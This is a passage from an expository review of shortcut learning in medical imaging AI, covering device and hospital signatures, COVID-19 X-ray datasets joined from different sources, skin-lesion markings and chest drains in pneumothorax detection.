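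This experiment also helps explain the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The combined network did no worse at Indiana than it did within Mount Sinai or within the NIH. Most of the drop came from losing an advantage that the network had only when the test mixed the two hospitals. That advantage would never have helped a doctor choosing between patients in one hospital.

### Four devices of the same model

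Hospitals often use different equipment, which can create spurious correlations. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether giving every site the same machine would avoid this problem. They used photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique that can map blood oxygen. The device sends short laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light warms slightly and gives off ultrasound, which an arc of 256 sensors records.

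The researchers examined four devices of one model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, and found that each left its own fingerprint in the images. They traced the fingerprints to several physical causes:

- Four sensors on device 1 were broken, which left streaks. On device 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which left a different pattern of streaks.
- Electromagnetic interference produced faint rings in images from device 1 but not from device 2.
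- The devices differed in the energy of their laser at each wavelength and in the thermal noise of their sensors.
- The membranes over the probes differed in how much light they scattered. Skin also appeared about 1.6 mm deeper on device 2, probably because the two probes held different amounts of the fluid behind the membrane.

Bender and colleagues then tried to remove the fingerprints from images of people's calves, which they had only for devices 1 and 2. They realigned the early sensors, filled in the broken ones from their neighbours, suppressed the interference, averaged repeated frames and shifted each image so that the skin lay at the same depth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical dependence between the images and the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189. After correction, the dependence between the images and the patient's disease was only 0.043, so the images were still much more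 strongly related to the device than to the disease.

A network trained on the corrected images of 160 people told the two devices apart with an AUC of 1.0 on images of 64 others. When it saw only a patch of tissue 6 mm square, about 4% of the image, the AUC was still 1.0 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.89 with just one. With a 3 mm patch, the AUCs were 0.98 and 0.74. The differences between the devices are therefore present in the tissue part of the image too, and cropping out the visible artifacts does not remove them.

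### Varying the correlation between device and disease

The calf images came from 295 people, of whom 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. About half of the people imaged on each device had the disease, so the device was of little use for predicting it. To test what happens when device and disease are correlated, Bender and colleagues chose subsets of these people in which the correlation had different strengths. The correlations were therefore artificial, although the device fingerprints in the images were natural.

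They measured each correlation with the phi coefficient, φ, which describes the association between two yes-or-no variables. If *N* is the number of people in a group, then

φ = (*N*<sub>1,diseased</sub> × *N*<sub>2,healthy</sub> − *N*<sub>2,diseased</sub> × *N*<sub>1,healthy</sub>) / √(*N*<sub>1</sub> × *N*<sub>2</sub> × *N*<sub>diseased</sub> × *N*<sub>healthy</sub>),

where 1 and 2 are the devices. A value of 0 means that disease is equally common on both. At +1 all the diseased people were imaged on device 1 and all the healthy people on device 2, and at −1 the reverse. Each training set had 96 people, 48 per device and 48 with the disease. In one of them, device 1 had 36 healthy and 12 diseased people while device 2 had 12 healthy and 36 diseased, so φ was (12 × 12 − 36 × 36)/48², or −0.5.

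Correlations of this size do occur when researchers combine data from different hospitals. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, the counts in Zech and colleagues' study give a φ of about 0.49 between hospital and pneumonia. In some early COVID-19 collections, the correlation between source and disease was close to perfect, because the diseased and healthy images came from different sources.

Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the disease at nine values of φ. They tested all of them on the same 64 people, reweighting the results to calculate what the AUC would be at other values of φ. Bender and colleagues report these AUCs:

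| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| +0.5 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The network trained at −1 detected only the device. Its AUCs equal ½(1 − φ), the formula for a model that uses only the hospital, because *p* − *q* equals −φ when each category has the same number of people and disease is more common with device 2.

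Training with a correlation of −0.5 is closer to what happens in practice. That network would have had an AUC of 0.82 on an internal test with the same correlation, compared with 0.76 for the network trained without a correlation, so a developer would probably have chosen the worse network. Its AUC fell to 0.68 where the device had no connection with disease, and to 0.34, well below chance, where the correlation was fully reversed.

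Most people imaged on device 1 in this training set were healthy, and the network missed disease more often on device 1 than on device 2, with sensitivity 31 percentage points lower. It also raised fewer false alarms on device 1, with specificity 50 points higher.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 64 test subjects, the confidence interval around the AUC of 0.68 runs from 0.57 to 0.79. Training at +0.5 lowered the AUC less, to 0.75 on a balanced test. Devices 1 and 2 were different versions of the model, only one of which had the European safety marking, so some of the fingerprint may come from the version and not the individual machine. Bender and colleagues add that the disease was hard to see and the device trivial to recognise. A network might rely less on the device if the disease were more obvious.

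Using a single machine does not necessarily prevent spurious correlations, because the images it produces change over time as its sensors wear out and its software changes. If a study images its patients in one year and its healthy volunteers in the next, these changes will be correlated with the disease.

### Brain scans and tissue slides

In some brain scan data, both the site's signature in the images and its correlation with diagnosis arose without any intervention. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from several sites, and the mix of patients and healthy controls varied widely among them. Oregon, for example, contributed 6 people with ADHD and 28 controls. A linear model given only the site had 66.0% accuracy for ADHD, while the model trained on brain scans had 67.4%. For autism, the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%.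 The ADHD result doesn't show that the scan model relied on the site, but because the site alone gave nearly the same accuracy, 67.4% is weak evidence that the scan model detected ADHD.

A network can identify where a scan was taken even after its brightness has been standardised. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, a network identified the site of brain scans from people with and without Parkinson's disease 85% of the time, both before and after standardisation. Its accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers replaced the scans with maps of how each brain's shape differed from a template. The maps discard most of the scanner's influence on brightness, along with anything about the disease that doesn't affect shape.

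Pathology has the same problem, because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slides differently. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* examined more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour samples from many hospitals. Even after the usual colour corrections, networks could identify the contributing hospital from its signature in the slides. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also varied between hospitals, so the signatures inflated networks' apparent accuracy in predicting all three. The paper proposed dividing the data so that no hospital appeared in both the training and the validation sets. This gives a more reliable estimate of accuracy but does not stop a network from learning the signatures.

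Many pathology classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of slides to summarise images. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them and could predict the hospital from the summaries more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on the summaries misclassified a cancer, it was typically because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

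*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and slides from 34 medical centres, and found the weakness in all 20 models. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the hospital could be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

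How much this affects a diagnosis depends on the foundation model. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on summaries from six models, using slides from two hospitals at a time. They raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from 0 to 1, kept the number of slides fixed, and always tested on slides with no such correlation. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose. When the same method was used to combine each slide's patches, accuracy averaged 85% for the best model and about 67% for the worst across all correlation levels and all four datasets.

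Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical method that estimates each hospital's effect on the summaries and subtracts it. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 comparisons. Changing the foundation model itself has given better results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against differences in stain and scanner led every tested model to group images more by tissue and less by hospital, with almost no change in how well the summaries separated the tissue classes.

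### Training on more hospitals

A common recommendation is to train on data from many hospitals so that no single hospital's signature dominates, and some evidence supports it. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on data from two hospitals had a higher AUC at Indiana than either network trained on one, although the small number of cases there makes the comparison uncertain. Among the 20 pathology models, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness to the hospital. However, foundation models learn largely from images without diagnoses, so at that stage they have no diagnosis to associate with the hospital.

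Adding labelled images is riskier. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise each of nine labels in chest X-rays, first with one collection and then with a second added. The images came from four collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH's and PadChest. They tested each network on both collections and recorded its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of patients it handled worst. The four groups were the diseased and the healthy patients from each of the two hospitals.

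Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test, which should have made the task easier. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other cases had come from having more images.

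They attribute the losses to a spurious correlation created by combining the collections. A pneumothorax appears in 9.25% of CheXpert images and 0.31% of PadChest images. Within either collection, every image comes from the same hospital, so the hospital can't help predict disease. In the combined data, a CheXpert image is about 30 times as likely as a PadChest image to show a pneumothorax. A network that uses this difference will do better on diseased patients from CheXpert and healthy patients from PadChest, and worse on the other two groups. That pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell.

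Losses tended to be larger when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease than the original. The shortcut may not be the only reason, because adding mostly healthy patients also makes a disease rarer in the training data, which lowers a network's scores and leads it to miss more diseased patients at a fixed threshold. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

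The obvious correction is to equalise the disease rates, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower rate. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, but only 33 of these ended up better than training on one hospital alone. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had not done harm, probably because it discarded so much data. Matching CheXpert's rate of pneumothorax, for example, would require discarding about 97% of PadChest. Bender and colleagues likewise expect using many devices to help only if each device has enough diseased and healthy patients.

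Adding training data from more sources can also fail to improve a model's performance at a new hospital. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained networks on three public collections of retinal photographs. Networks trained on one collection had an average AUC of 0.913 on that collection and 0.702 on the others. Training on two collections and testing on the third gave 0.695, no better than training on one. Randomly varying the colours of the training images raised the average on the other collections from 0.702 to 0.754. This variation exposes a network to many styles of colour, rather than the two it would see in two collections. The collections were small (485 to 705 images), so the result may not apply to larger ones.

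Combining data from different hospitals can lower a model's accuracy even when the data contain no images. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied models that predict deaths from tables of intensive-care records. They found that adding another hospital's records sometimes reduced accuracy, which they explain as a trade-off between the amount of data and how closely the data resemble the target hospital's patients. They suggest measuring how different a hospital's data are before adding them.

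Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy for some patients falls. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), adding intensive-care data from any other hospital to one target hospital's data raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but lowered it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Adding data from the hospital with the most patients from a given group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group.

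## Visible marks and image collections joined from different sources

Many acquisition artifacts are easy to see once someone points them out. X-rays carry letters, arrows and borders, and photographs of skin often include a ruler, a line of ink or a coloured sticker. These marks can go unnoticed because radiologists and dermatologists learn to ignore them and nobody inspects every image in a collection of 100,000. They matter most when researchers take diseased cases from one collection and healthy cases from another, because any difference between the collections then also separates the diseased cases from the healthy ones.

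### COVID-19 images from two collections

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce and slow, but most hospitals had an X-ray machine. Researchers soon published networks that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Images of infected patients were scarce, so many researchers gathered these online and took their negative cases from an older archive.

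DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint published in a journal in 2021. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays of 262 patients from GitHub-COVID, a collection of figures from scientific papers and other images from the web. Their negative cases came from the NIH's ChestX-ray14. Because each source supplied only one class, a model could reach a perfect AUC of 1.0 by identifying the source, without using the lungs at all.

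The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the three worked, calls this situation worst-case confounding. Some of the usual remedies cannot work here, such as training a network to find features that do not reveal which source an image came from. If the source and the diagnosis coincide exactly, a network that cannot tell the sources apart cannot detect the disease either.

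DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on this dataset and tested it on a second one from the Valencia region of Spain. The network did very well on held-out images from the first dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. (If performance means the margin above chance, halving it would take an AUC of 1.0 down to 0.75.) They then trained a network on the Spanish dataset and tested it on the first. They had expected it to transfer better because one research team had published both the positive and the negative Spanish images, all from the same region, but its performance dropped by a similar amount. The negative Spanish images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

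They also checked whether the drop came from the models' complexity or from Spanish cases too mild to see on an X-ray. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better on the external images. The drop also persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, which makes mild cases a less likely explanation.

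*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with a harder task, telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. A network trained on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and pneumonia images from the NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The perfect score was suspicious because the two diseases can look alike on an X-ray. The network probably did worse than chance on the other sources because their COVID-19 images looked more like the NIH's images than like the German ones. When the training images for both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on the training sources and 0.63 on images from other sources.

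### Which parts of the image the networks used

A drop in performance does not show what a network relied on, so DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers (tokens indicating left or right). In some images, the most strongly highlighted areas were the bottom corners or the diaphragm. The maps also highlighted arrows that had been added to figures for publication, which appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images.

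They then trained a generative adversarial network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. In this kind of system, one network redraws images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to their new class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers used.

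Neither method isolates the effect of one mark, so the researchers manually swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive image (dividing the odds by about 280). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds as much.

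The network also responded to the position of patients' shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a COVID-19-negative image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show that a mark or a change of position can influence the network's prediction, but not how often either one determines it.

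### Standing and portable X-rays

The patient's position is harder to dismiss than a letter in the corner of the image, because it is related to how ill the patient is. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back, which gives a posterior-anterior (PA) view. A patient too ill to stand has the X-ray in bed, with a portable machine. The detector goes behind the back and the beam enters from the front, which gives an anterior-posterior (AP) view. In this view, the heart is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow, and the shoulder blades overlap more of the lungs. Technicians often also mark the image "AP" or "portable".

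A network that recognises the view therefore learns something about severity. Suppose that 70% of a hospital's pneumonia patients and 20% of its other patients have portable X-rays. A model that detects only the view has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.2), or 0.75. Among patients in bed, its AUC is 0.5, because they all have the same view. The doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knew that the patient could not stand, so the model adds nothing to the doctor's judgement. It would also give a high score to a patient who is in bed because of a broken hip.

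The association between the view and COVID-19 also depends on hospital policy. A hospital may use portable machines for patients with an infectious disease, even a mild one, to keep them out of the radiology department. That would strengthen the association without any change in the disease.

Excluding X-rays of patients who were lying down does not remove the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues kept only PA images and AP images of upright patients, their saliency maps still highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which they attribute to differences in view and positioning.

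### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

If the second hospital in the example also uses portable machines for 70% of its pneumonia patients and 20% of the rest, the model that detects only the view will have an AUC of 0.75 there too, even though it detects no pneumonia at either hospital. An external test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut's association with the disease differs between the two sources.

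DeGrave and colleagues tested whether this could have happened with their data. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray, and both predictions stayed accurate on the external images. The difference in patient position between positive and negative cases also appeared in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the external test could therefore also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts accounted for all of the half lost on the external test.

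In the other experiment, the network that Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained with Spanish COVID-19 images was 88% accurate on COVID-19 images from Arkansas, compared with 68% for the one trained with German images. The Spanish images may have taught the network more about the disease, or they may have shared an artifact with the American ones, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

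The results of further training on images from new sites can be just as ambiguous. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved their network's accuracy on two new sources by training it on 80 images from each. However, the new COVID-19 images all came from Spain and the new pneumonia images all came from Stanford, so the network could have improved by learning to recognise the two new sources. Heat maps of the image areas it used were inconclusive.

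### Children as the comparison group

Ben Ahmed and colleagues list 12 COVID-19 studies that took their normal or pneumonia images from a collection of children aged one to five, while the average COVID-19 patient was over 40. A small child's ribcage differs from an adult's in size and shape, and convolutional networks can learn size. A network that only distinguished adults from small children would score almost perfectly on such a dataset, but would then classify nearly every adult as having COVID-19.

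Cleaning visible marks off the images would not have removed the age difference between the groups. Testing on external data would not have exposed the problem either if the healthy cases there were also children. The remedy was to compare adults with adults, which required checking where the images came from.

The COVID-19 literature had many such problems. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and 62 after a quality check, and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Their reasons included flawed methods as well as biased data, so the result does not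 show how many models relied on shortcuts.

The models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Ink, rulers and coloured patches on skin

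Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. If they photograph the mole after marking it, the ink shows that they were suspicious of it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such ink affected a melanoma classifier already on sale in Europe, using images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink.

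| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| With ink, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms and raised the average melanoma score of the benign moles from 0.16 to 0.54. Because each mole was compared with itself, differences between patients cannot explain the change. The higher sensitivity does not offset the added false alarms, since it reflects only one more melanoma detected out of 23, and a classifier that gave everything higher scores would also have caught it.

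Ink marks on the skin may well predict melanoma in most clinics, because dermatologists everywhere mark the moles that worry them. But a classifier that relied on the ink would be of little use, because it would repeat the dermatologist's suspicion instead of assessing the mole independently.

Rulers can have the same effect. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In their training images, lesions with a ruler beside them were more often malignant, probably because doctors measure lesions that concern them. Rulers also appear in the ISIC archive. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) examined rulers and six other artifacts: ink, hair, dark corners, coloured patches, and the edges and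 bubbles of the gel that doctors put on the skin.

Coloured patches in the ISIC archive push predictions towards benign, unlike ink, which leads to unnecessary biopsies. These oval stickers appear beside many benign moles and no malignant ones. Many of the images with patches come from a study of moles in children, who very rarely get melanoma, so the patches are another result of joining collections. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained a standard network on ISIC images and then digitally added patches to pictures of cancers. The network misclassified more of the cancers as benign, an error that could lead a doctor to leave a melanoma in place.

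### Cropping and masking

Removing the marks before training or testing can work when a mark is the main problem. Cropping the inked photographs reduced the false alarms from 58 to 3. The uncropped photographs without ink had produced 17, so something else around the moles may also have been raising the scores. Nauta and colleagues painted over the coloured patches with benign skin and retrained their network, which neutralised that shortcut.

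Cropping has been much less effective on chest X-rays from joined collections. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used software to trace the lungs and kept only the rectangle around them, which removed the dates, letters and arrows in the corners. After this cropping, their AUCs were 1.00 on the training sources and 0.38 on other sources. The cropped images still show the heart, the spine and the size of the chest.

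A stricter method blacks out everything except the lungs, but the lung region still contains traces of how the image was made. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of these traces, contrast and sharpness, in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. Correcting them is difficult because disease also changes the contrast of an X-ray.

Zhang and colleagues built what they called shortcut detectives to find out whether a dataset contained these shortcuts. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, altered the sharpness of a random half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could learn only sharpness. They trained a second network the same way on contrast. They then checked both on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the positive and negative images came from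 the same hospitals and months. As they had hoped, the AUCs for separating positive from negative cases were near 0.5, and rose to 1.0 when they deliberately altered the images in one class.

They then applied the detectives to COVIDx, a popular public dataset that combines images from several sources. The sharpness detective separated COVID-19 cases from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognize COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

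Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested both on those three collections:

| Trained on | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia hospitals | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect internal score was by far the worse of the two. An AUC of 0.78 is probably close to the limit of what can be learned about COVID-19 from X-rays like these, though it is well below the near-perfect figures of 2020. Even 0.78 could be partly due to correlations with age or the view of the X-ray, which would also hold at the other hospitals.

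The Valencia results also suggest that joining the collections caused the problem. DeGrave and colleagues paired positive images from the region's hospitals with negative images from an older archive, and their network learned to tell the two sources apart. Zhang and colleagues took both positive and negative images from the region's hospitals in the same months of 2020, and neither detection method found much difference between them.

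Masking also has drawbacks. The outline of the lungs still shows their size, which is related to age and sex. Software may fail to trace a badly infected lung, because fluid makes it as white as the tissue around it. Ben Ahmed and colleagues discarded images where the tracing had clearly failed. If those images came mostly from the sickest patients, discarding them would have left these patients underrepresented in the data. Masks can also remove real evidence of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Researchers also use masking as an audit method, as Sourget and colleagues did with PadChest.

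### Borders and framing in newer models

Another approach is to change the training rather than the images. In *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (2024), Haynes compared two starting points for COVID-19 classifiers. The common practice was to fine-tune a network trained on everyday photographs on a small COVID-19 dataset, which Haynes found encouraged shortcuts. Networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost less performance on external data, and covering areas outside the lungs affected them less.

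Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, use the term framing sensitivity for a model's tendency to change its prediction when the surroundings of the evidence change and the evidence itself does not. To estimate it, they made a heat map of the areas that contributed to each prediction and added up its values inside the lungs (*E*<sub>in</sub>) and outside them (*E*<sub>out</sub>). The share outside is

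*E*<sub>out</sub> / (*E*<sub>in</sub> + *E*<sub>out</sub>).

This share was between 30% and 37% across nine networks with ordinary training. Batchuluun and colleagues then added a second network that learned to tell the heat maps from outlines of the lungs, and penalised the classifier when its heat maps did not resemble an outline. The share fell to between 24% and 31%, and the classifiers became slightly more accurate.

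These figures suggest that recent classifiers still use the borders and background, but the evidence is indirect. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network seems to use, and some areas outside the lungs are relevant. A more direct test would change the border and record whether the diagnosis changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the laterality markers. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The experiment used a single dataset drawn from several sources, and the researchers added rotated and flipped copies of some images before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of the same X-ray may be in both.

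The exact percentages deserve little weight. In June, the group reported that an ordinary DenseNet-121 had 67.5% of its heat map inside the lungs. In August, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) gave 90.4% for the same design on the same dataset, using what appears to be the same measure. Both papers acknowledge that their masks outline the lungs and not the diseased areas, so a network's heat map can fall inside the mask even when the network uses the wrong evidence. In some misclassified cases, the new training had narrowed the network's focus to a small part of the lung, and the network missed other relevant areas.

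Tests at new hospitals also still show large drops in performance. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a model called CORONET detected 52% of COVID-19 cases in Leeds and 26% in an international dataset, and its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.60. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on a new network component, reports two more cases. A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate there and 79.5% accurate on a collection from other countries. It still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.949, but it classified 41% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia. A skin classifier trained on images from Vienna detected 45.2% of melanomas in its own collection and 18.6% in images from Barcelona. Nobody has traced either drop to a visible mark, and differences in patients, cameras or labels could also have caused them.

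## Traces of treatment and clinical decisions

Some of the information a network can read from an image comes from decisions doctors have already made. A treatment such as a chest drain may be visible in the image. A doctor's suspicion can also leave traces, because it affects how urgently the doctor orders the image, which department takes it and on which machine. Such facts about how a hospital handled a patient are called care-process variables. A model that relies on them only repeats a doctor's judgement, as does a model that relies on ink around a mole.

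These traces are common because hospitals take many images after diagnosis. ChestX-ray14 averages between three and four X-rays per patient. A doctor may find a pneumothorax on the first X-ray, insert a drain, and then order several more to check that the lung is expanding again. If the later reports still mention the pneumothorax, the labelling software counts all of these X-rays as positive, although only the first shows the patient before treatment.

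### Pneumothorax and chest drains

A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The standard treatment is a drain, a plastic tube that a doctor passes through the chest wall to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 that matched the published results of a well-known earlier model. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain, then labelled the test set for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

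| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed it because they may have a pneumothorax that nobody has noticed. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so the doctor learns nothing new when software detects their pneumothorax.

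Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which a good average conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subset of a class. Suppose a model detects 95% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 40% of those without. If 80% of cases have drains, its overall sensitivity is 84%, which hides how often it misses untreated patients. The researchers found that a subset is at risk when it is rare, when its labels are poor, when its signs are subtle, or when a spurious feature helps with the rest of the class.

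Reviewing errors reveals the subset only if someone recognises what the errors have in common, so the team also tried an automatic method, which grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them. It produced one group with many errors, where 17% of the images had drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. The method found nothing useful in a collection of limb X-rays.

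### Whether networks really use the drain

The difference in AUC does not prove that the network relied on drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so cases without a drain may be harder to see. Later studies addressed this alternative explanation.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax cases and 300 other X-rays without drains. The average AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the original NIH result, using drain labels from a separate network. These replications show that the difference is real, but they don't rule out that untreated cases are harder.

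Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide better evidence, because a network that uses the drain should give them higher scores than other patients without the disease. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The researchers also linked drains to differences in accuracy between men and women.

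Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, made the conflict between drain and disease as sharp as possible. They selected CheXpert images so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases in training had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They then tested a DenseNet on two kinds of comparison:

- When the pneumothorax cases had drains and the others did not, the AUC was 0.995.
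- When the pneumothorax cases had no drains and the others did, the AUC was 0.23.

The second figure means that in 77% of pairs, the network gave the higher score to the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax. A difference in how visible the disease is would be very unlikely to cause this reversal. However, the test set had only 100 images, and another network supplied the drain labels. The researchers also set the strength of the correlation, so the result shows what a network can learn from drains but doesn't measure how much an ordinary model relies on them.

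### How many patients had a drain

Researchers disagree about how common drains are in the NIH data. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two people without medical training label 3,709 pneumothorax X-rays from the dataset, after studying guides to what drains look like. The team kept the 3,543 X-rays on which both annotators were certain. Using these labels, Olesen and colleagues found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women, far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had reported.

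The two samples came from different patients, because Cheplygina and colleagues excluded everyone whose X-rays the radiologist had labelled. Dropping the uncertain images may also have changed the proportion. Their labels seem reasonably good, since a drain detector trained on them had an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.93 when tested against the radiologist's labels.

The AUCs in the 2019 study also suggest a figure lower than 80%. If both subsets were compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC must be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by the share of cases with drains. A share of 80% would give 0.91, while the reported 0.87 implies about 59%. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set have drains, or 63%. The exact share is uncertain, but in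 all of these samples a large part of the "pneumothorax" class consists of patients already treated. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a study of other data in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had a tube and sensitivity fell by 13.2% without tubes.

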